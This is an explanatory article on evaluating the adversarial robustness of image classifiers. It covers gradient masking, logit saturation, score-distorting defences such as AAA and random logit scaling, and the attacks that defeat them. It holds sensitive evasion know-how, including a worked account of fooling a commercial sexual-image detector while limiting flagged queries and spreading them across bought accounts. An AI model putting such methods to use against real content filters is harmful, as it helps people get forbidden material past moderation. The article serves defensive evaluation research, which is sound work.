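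How closely the substitute may resemble the target depends on what an attacker is allowed to know under the claim. If the developers only multiplied the logits by 100, the original network is a perfect substitute, and every adversarial example for it works on the deployed model. But a customer doesn't have that network, so for a realistic test the evaluator should train a substitute on data a customer could obtain, or on labels collected through the interface, and count those queries.

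### Why no single repair is enough

Each repair addresses one obstacle, and a model can have several. Using logits recovers information lost in the softmax, but not information lost in saturated units inside the network. Making the loss scale-free doesn't smooth a jagged loss surface. For example, the k-winners-take-all defence, which sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero, makes the network discontinuous. Both PGD variants left its accuracy above 30%, and FAB didn't reduce it at all. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images after Croce and Hein gave the attack ten restarts and doubled its queries. On the model with Jacobian regularisation, PGD broke the defence, while Square Attack left accuracy at 71%.

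DLR is usually the better loss on deterministic models, but cross-entropy worked better on most of the randomised models that Croce and Hein tested. They explain that cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has changed, so the image stays misclassified when the model's random component changes. An evaluator can correct for saturation without losing this advantage by rescaling the logits instead of dropping cross-entropy.

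Tramèr and colleagues say that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They recommend starting with something close to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and adding complexity only if that fails, because failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose. When the loss was hard to differentiate, they also used score-based and label-only attacks, even though they had the models' weights, so an evaluator with white-box access doesn't have to use gradients.

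### Robustness that survives

A model that masks its gradients may still be robust, as the ballot-reading ResNet-20 seems to be at small budgets. The level-set model is another example. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 79.7%, which greatly overstated its robustness, but its accuracy under all four attacks together was still 40.2%. Its designers had reported 43.2%, so an evaluator who dismissed the model because of its vanishing gradients would have made a larger error than they did.

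An evaluator should check which component of a defence makes the model robust. Croce and Hein tested the Max-Mahalanobis loss with and without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained model kept 43.5% accuracy and the other kept none, so the robustness seems to come from the adversarial training. To find out whether a saturating component adds anything, the evaluator needs to run the same corrected attacks on a control model with the same architecture and training but without that component. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

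### What to report

A report should give enough detail for readers to see why two evaluations of the same network disagree:

- Outputs: state whether each attack read logits, probabilities or labels, how many digits it received, and whether the attacked model included the softmax.
- Precision: give the number format of the network and of the loss, and any change made for the attack.
- Losses: name the loss for every attack, the temperature or rescaling rule, and the number of target classes.
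- Budgets: give the perturbation budget and norm, the number of steps and restarts, and the query limit per input. Queries spent on finding a starting point or training a substitute also count.
- Convergence: plot accuracy against steps or queries from the very start.
- Worst result for each input: give the accuracy under each attack, and also the share of inputs that survived all of them. On one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models, the best single attack left 29.1% and the four together left 26.9%.

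## Does hiding or distorting the scores protect a deployed model?

The operator of a service may want to make its scores uninformative, even though this makes the model harder to evaluate. If outsiders can only submit images and read the replies, an attack that needs a hundred times as many queries costs more, takes longer and is easier to notice. Some attackers will give up, even though the model still has all the same adversarial examples.

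*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argues for distorting the scores. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Square Attack cut accuracy from 94.8% to 39.4% with 100 queries per image and to 0.1% with 2,500. Adversarial training kept accuracy at 67.4% after 2,500 queries but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.0%. A layer that edits the scores after the prediction needs no retraining and can leave every label unchanged. The paper adds that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, so an attacker who can't use the scores is much worse off.

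### Withholding and rounding

The simplest design returns only the label. Score-based attacks then lack the scores they need, but honest users can't tell a confident answer from a guess.

Rounding the scores hides the least near the decision boundary, where the attacker needs the most detail. Even scores rounded to two decimals reveal a change in the margin of about 0.04 there. Some services return coarser scores. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, attacked a commercial detector of sexual images that returns only a whole number from 1 to 5. They treated a 4 or a 5 as "flagged" and used a label-only method.

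### Scores that move the wrong way

To keep returning scores, Chen and colleagues designed AAA, a layer that misleads the attacker. It divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the slope inside each one. For a true margin m between 0 and 6, the linear version's target for the reported margin is 6 − m.

Suppose an attack lowers the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9. The reported margin drops from 11.9 to 0.1, so the attacker keeps the new image. If the next step lowers the true margin to 5, the reported margin rises to 1, so the attacker rejects it. Only a change large enough to flip the label would look like an improvement.

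The layer also tries to report a sensible confidence. It searches for logits z that minimise

|margin(z) − target margin| + β |top probability(z) − calibrated probability|

with β = 5. The calibrated probability comes from dividing the original logits by a temperature that the operator has fitted in advance. With this layer, the CIFAR-10 network kept 80.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack.

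An attacker can beat the linear version by looking for higher reported margins instead of lower ones. In Chen and colleagues' test, limited to 100 queries, this reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%. They proposed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin follows a wave, so that neither search direction always works. Its accuracy was 76.4% under the reversed search.

Two groups have since broken AAA-sine with the same idea. The attacker alternates between searching for lower scores and searching for higher ones, switching direction whenever several candidates in a row fail to make progress. Dashtbani and colleagues call this the Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with 2,500 queries per image.

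An attacker only has to notice a lack of progress to change direction, even without knowing which defence it faces. Chen and colleagues had argued that attackers lack this knowledge and need queries and effort to get it, which is true in general but gives little protection here. The defence did still increase the number of queries, with successful Pendulum runs taking 2,946 on average, against 115 for Square Attack on the undefended network.

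Fu and colleagues responded with a layer that splits each interval into narrow bands. In every second band, the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and in the others it rises, so no direction is reliable for long. The most successful of their four attack variants, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape such traps, left 66.3% accuracy on one defended ImageNet network. But this variant is a poor attack in general, since it left 61.5% on the same network without the defence, where ordinary Square Attack left 3.1%. The 66.3% is therefore weak evidence of what a better adaptive attack would achieve.

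### Random scaling is mostly saturation

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence called Random Logit Scaling, which multiplies all the logits by a new random factor at every query. They draw the factor uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The label never changes, but the same image gets a different score each time. Square Attack keeps the image with the best score so far, so one small factor can produce a score that later candidates rarely beat.

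With the wide range, the layer acts much like the saturated softmax. For the two-class cat picture with a margin of 0.9, any factor above about 18 makes the top probability exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and 98% of the draws exceed that. The reported calibration error is consistent with this. A model that reports a confidence of 1 for nearly every image would have a calibration error close to its misclassification rate. The CIFAR-10 network in the test misclassifies 4.47% of images, and its calibration error with the wide range was 4.48%.

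With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, the wide range reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43% on this network and from 100% to 49% on an ImageNet network. The successful runs on the ImageNet network took only 14 queries on average, so they probably succeeded more because of the stripes Square Attack starts with than because of its search. Among attacks that estimate gradients, the defence reduced the success rate of the bandit attack on the CIFAR-10 network to 1.6%, but that of NES only to 73%.

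When Dashtbani and colleagues raised the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000, the attack success rate against the wide range rose only from 44.5% to 46.2%. They took this as a sign of genuine robustness, but a stalled attack would also gain little from more queries, and the labels show that all the adversarial examples still exist.

Attackers can average out the noise by sending each image several times. With the wide range, Square Attack succeeded on 43% of images when it averaged ten replies and on 76% when it averaged 25. Averaging 100 replies did no better, perhaps because 10,000 queries then allow only 100 steps. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that enough repetition can remove the randomness, but reply that it multiplies the number of queries and makes the attack easier to detect, which is fair if the operator looks for repeated images.

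With three or more classes, however, an attack should be possible with fewer queries than averaging needs. The random factor cancels in the ratio behind the DLR loss, just as a fixed factor does. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could compute the ratio from a single reply. If the service returned probabilities instead, the attacker could use their logarithms, as long as the small probabilities had not been rounded to zero. The researchers tested averaging but not this attack, so its success is an inference from the arithmetic.

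### Turning the gradient

The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues chooses its distortion by optimisation. Let f be the difference between the two largest probabilities, and f̃ the same difference in the altered vector p̃ that the service returns. The defence aims to solve

minimise ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩ subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ

while keeping the top class the same. The inner product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, so an attacker who follows the returned scores would be moving away from the boundary. The limit ξ, set to 0.5, restricts the sum of the changes to all the probabilities.

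The defence cannot find an exact solution, because changing the output also changes the gradient the attacker sees. Instead, it computes an ideal direction from the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each logit responds to each pixel. A numerical solver then looks for probabilities whose gradient, computed as if the logits were unaltered, matches that direction. Finally, the defence rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and if the top class has changed, it swaps the values of the new and original top classes.

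On a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 1,000 queries, this reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. Random scaling with the narrow range reduced it to 47.3%, and AAA-sine to 43.4%. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, AAA-sine did better against the ordinary attack (26.7% versus 33.8%).

The measured angles don't fully explain the protection. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the returned scores pointed an average of 25 to 28 degrees away from the true direction. A step that is 27 degrees off still makes 89% as much progress as one in the true direction. By Javeri and colleagues' theorem, an angle of this size guarantees a wrong decision in only about 15% of very small random steps. Something else must contribute, perhaps sudden jumps in the solver's output between similar images.

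The next table gives success rates for Square Attack at a budget of 0.05. The networks and query limits differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Defence | Network and query limit | No defence | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | ResNet-18, 10,000 | 100% | 45.8% | 81.4%, changing direction |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | ResNet-18, 10,000 | 100% | 43.1% | 75.7%, averaging 25 replies |
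| Dashed Line Defense | RegNet-Y, 2,500 | 96.9% | 23.6% | 33.7%, accepting worse steps |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | ViT-B/16, 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1%, changing direction |

In the last row, the adapted attack did worse than the ordinary one. Javeri and colleagues report 30.1% as the worst case, but it is at least 33.8% in their main results. Their other adaptive test averages ten replies, which wastes queries because the defence always gives the same reply to the same input. Neither attack was designed for this defence, so there is little evidence that it withstands adaptive attackers.

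### The label is still there

None of these layers changes a label, so label-only attacks work as well with them as without. Dashtbani and colleagues say their method is ineffective against such attacks, and Fu and colleagues write that theirs "neither helps nor harms". The Gradient Confusion Defense also preserves the top class, so it doesn't protect against these attacks either.

However the operator distorts the scores, the attacker can ignore them, so the attack is never harder than the best label-only attack. Returning only the label would make the attack at least as hard, because it removes the scores altogether. The only advantage of distorting the scores instead is that users still receive them, which matters only if the scores are still useful.

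The label-only attacks RayS and ADBA often need only a few hundred queries, so many such attacks would fit within the table's limits of 1,000 to 10,000. Defenders reply that label-only attacks are slow. Chen and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both contrast thousands of queries for these attacks with dozens for score-based ones, which was a fair summary of the older attacks. If a paper reports 66% accuracy after 2,500 queries but tests only attacks that read the scores, an attacker with the same number of queries may be able to fool the model most of the time by ignoring the scores.

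Score masking has also been tried against membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Early versions of the attack relied on the model being more confident about records it had seen, so some defences masked the confidence scores and left the labels unchanged. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested how much they could alter a record before its label changed, since training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary. Their attacks did about as well as those that used the scores, and they defeated the masking defences.

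### Making the labels unreliable

An operator who wants to slow label-only attacks has to interfere with some labels. Adding random noise to every input does this, but it also causes errors for honest users. In an example from *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023), noise strong enough to raise robust accuracy against PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 by almost 13 percentage points lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 30 points.

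Zimmer and colleagues add the noise only when the model's top probability is below a threshold. For most genuine images it is above the threshold, but a label-only attack has to search near the decision boundary, where the top two classes have equal probability and so neither can exceed one half. This method raised robust accuracy against PopSkipJump by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2 points. Against SurFree, it raised robust accuracy by up to 34 points.

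Saturation would undermine this defence. If the logits of the cat-and-dog classifier are multiplied by 100, a threshold of 0.9 covers only images whose original margin is below 0.022, so an attack can get very close to the boundary before it encounters any noise. The operator would have to rescale the logits before applying the threshold, as Zimmer and colleagues do when they calibrate their models. Even then, noise raises the number of queries an attack needs without removing the adversarial examples, as the PopSkipJump experiments on randomised models showed.

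### Attacks that bring their own model

Transfer attacks are prepared on a similar model and need no scores from the target. Chen and colleagues dismiss them as unrealistic because they require training data like the target's. Debenedetti and colleagues note that these attacks have limited success because they are not tailored to the target model. Both objections are reasonable when the target was trained on an unusual private dataset, but less so when it was built from a public model.

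An attack can also combine a substitute network with queries. Chen and colleagues tested AAA against QueryNet, which trains substitute networks on the replies it receives. With 2,500 queries, QueryNet reduced the defended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 49.6%, compared with 80.6% under Square Attack. The undefended network fell to 0.03%, so AAA still helped, but much less than it did against Square Attack.

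### What honest users lose

To address the worry about confidence scores, Chen and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on CIFAR-10. Their layer reduced it from 3.5% to 2.5%. However, the layer includes temperature scaling and the undefended network had none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the distortion's effect on calibration.

The average can also hide errors on uncertain images, where users need the confidence most. With ten classes, an image with a true margin of 1 can't have a top probability above 73%, but AAA's target margin of 5 for that image would require at least 94%. The layer therefore has to compromise between the two parts of its objective. Few test images have margins this small, so errors on them barely affect the average.

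Dashtbani and colleagues accept that random scaling involves a trade-off and recommend it where the label matters more than the confidence. The method's small calibration error on CIFAR-10 partly reflects the network's high accuracy. On a task where the model is right only 77% of the time, reporting near certainty for every image would give a calibration error of about 23 percentage points.

The Gradient Confusion Defense distorts the scores most. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues measured an average total change of 0.58 and a maximum of 1.25, although the limit was 0.5. The excess probably arises because the rescaling and swapping come after the solver has applied the limit. A total change of 0.58 moves 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. The defence also makes each prediction about 15% slower. Javeri and colleagues justify the larger shift by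 arguing that it steers the attacker instead of merely adding noise, but users who rely on the reported probabilities receive distorted values on every query.

### When some queries cost more than others

The defenders' case is better where a query can get the attacker banned. A social network that filters images will hardly notice a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

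cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the extra cost when the filter labels the image as bad. From the published rules of two social networks, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

The label-only attacks tested were not designed to limit flagged queries, and about half or more of their queries were flagged. To reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 on an ImageNet classifier, RayS used 328 queries, 244 of them flagged, and HopSkipJump used 3,591, 1,789 of them flagged.

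Debenedetti and colleagues then modified the attacks to use more harmless queries and fewer flagged ones. Against the commercial detector, the modified RayS needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median distance of 32/255, compared with 172 for the original. Meta's published policy restricts an account for one day after seven violations. Under a similar rule, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25, which is inconvenient but feasible because accounts can be bought. The changes to the images were visible at this distance, so the detector was harder to fool than the academic models.

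For attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm, reducing the number of flagged queries required a much larger increase in total queries. The modified versions made 350 to 1,420 times as many, and Debenedetti and colleagues consider them likely impractical against a real service. How much flagging protects a filter therefore depends heavily on which kind of change the attacker can use.

Scores are less useful to an attacker when flagged queries can get an account banned. A score-based attack normally starts at the forbidden image itself, so nearly every query is flagged until the attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that any security-critical system would return confidence scores. If they are right, layers that distort scores are least needed in the services that penalize flagged queries most heavily, and banning accounts protects those services more than hiding scores does.

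### What an operator may claim

An operator who adds one of these layers can claim that specified attacks need more queries. For random scaling, they might claim that Square Attack with 10,000 queries succeeds on 43% of images instead of 100%, or on 76% if the attacker averages replies. They should also report how many queries the best available label-only attack needs, because an informed attacker would use that one. If the service bans accounts, the number of flagged queries before the attack succeeds is more informative than the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues propose flagged queries as a measure for defences.

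The threat model has to specify the form of the replies, whether the attacker knows about the layer, and whether the query limit applies to each image, each account or the attacker as a whole. If the limit is per account, an attacker with 25 accounts gets 25 times as many queries as an attacker with one.

None of this supports a claim of robustness, because a layer that preserves every label does not change a model's true robust accuracy, even if the measured accuracy rises. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for AAA, saying it would raise a model's AutoAttack result "in an undesirable manner".

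A claim about how many queries an attack needs should also be dated. An operator who relied in 2017 on the number of queries the Boundary Attack needed would since have lost most of that protection to newer label-only attacks that need fewer, even if the service had not changed.
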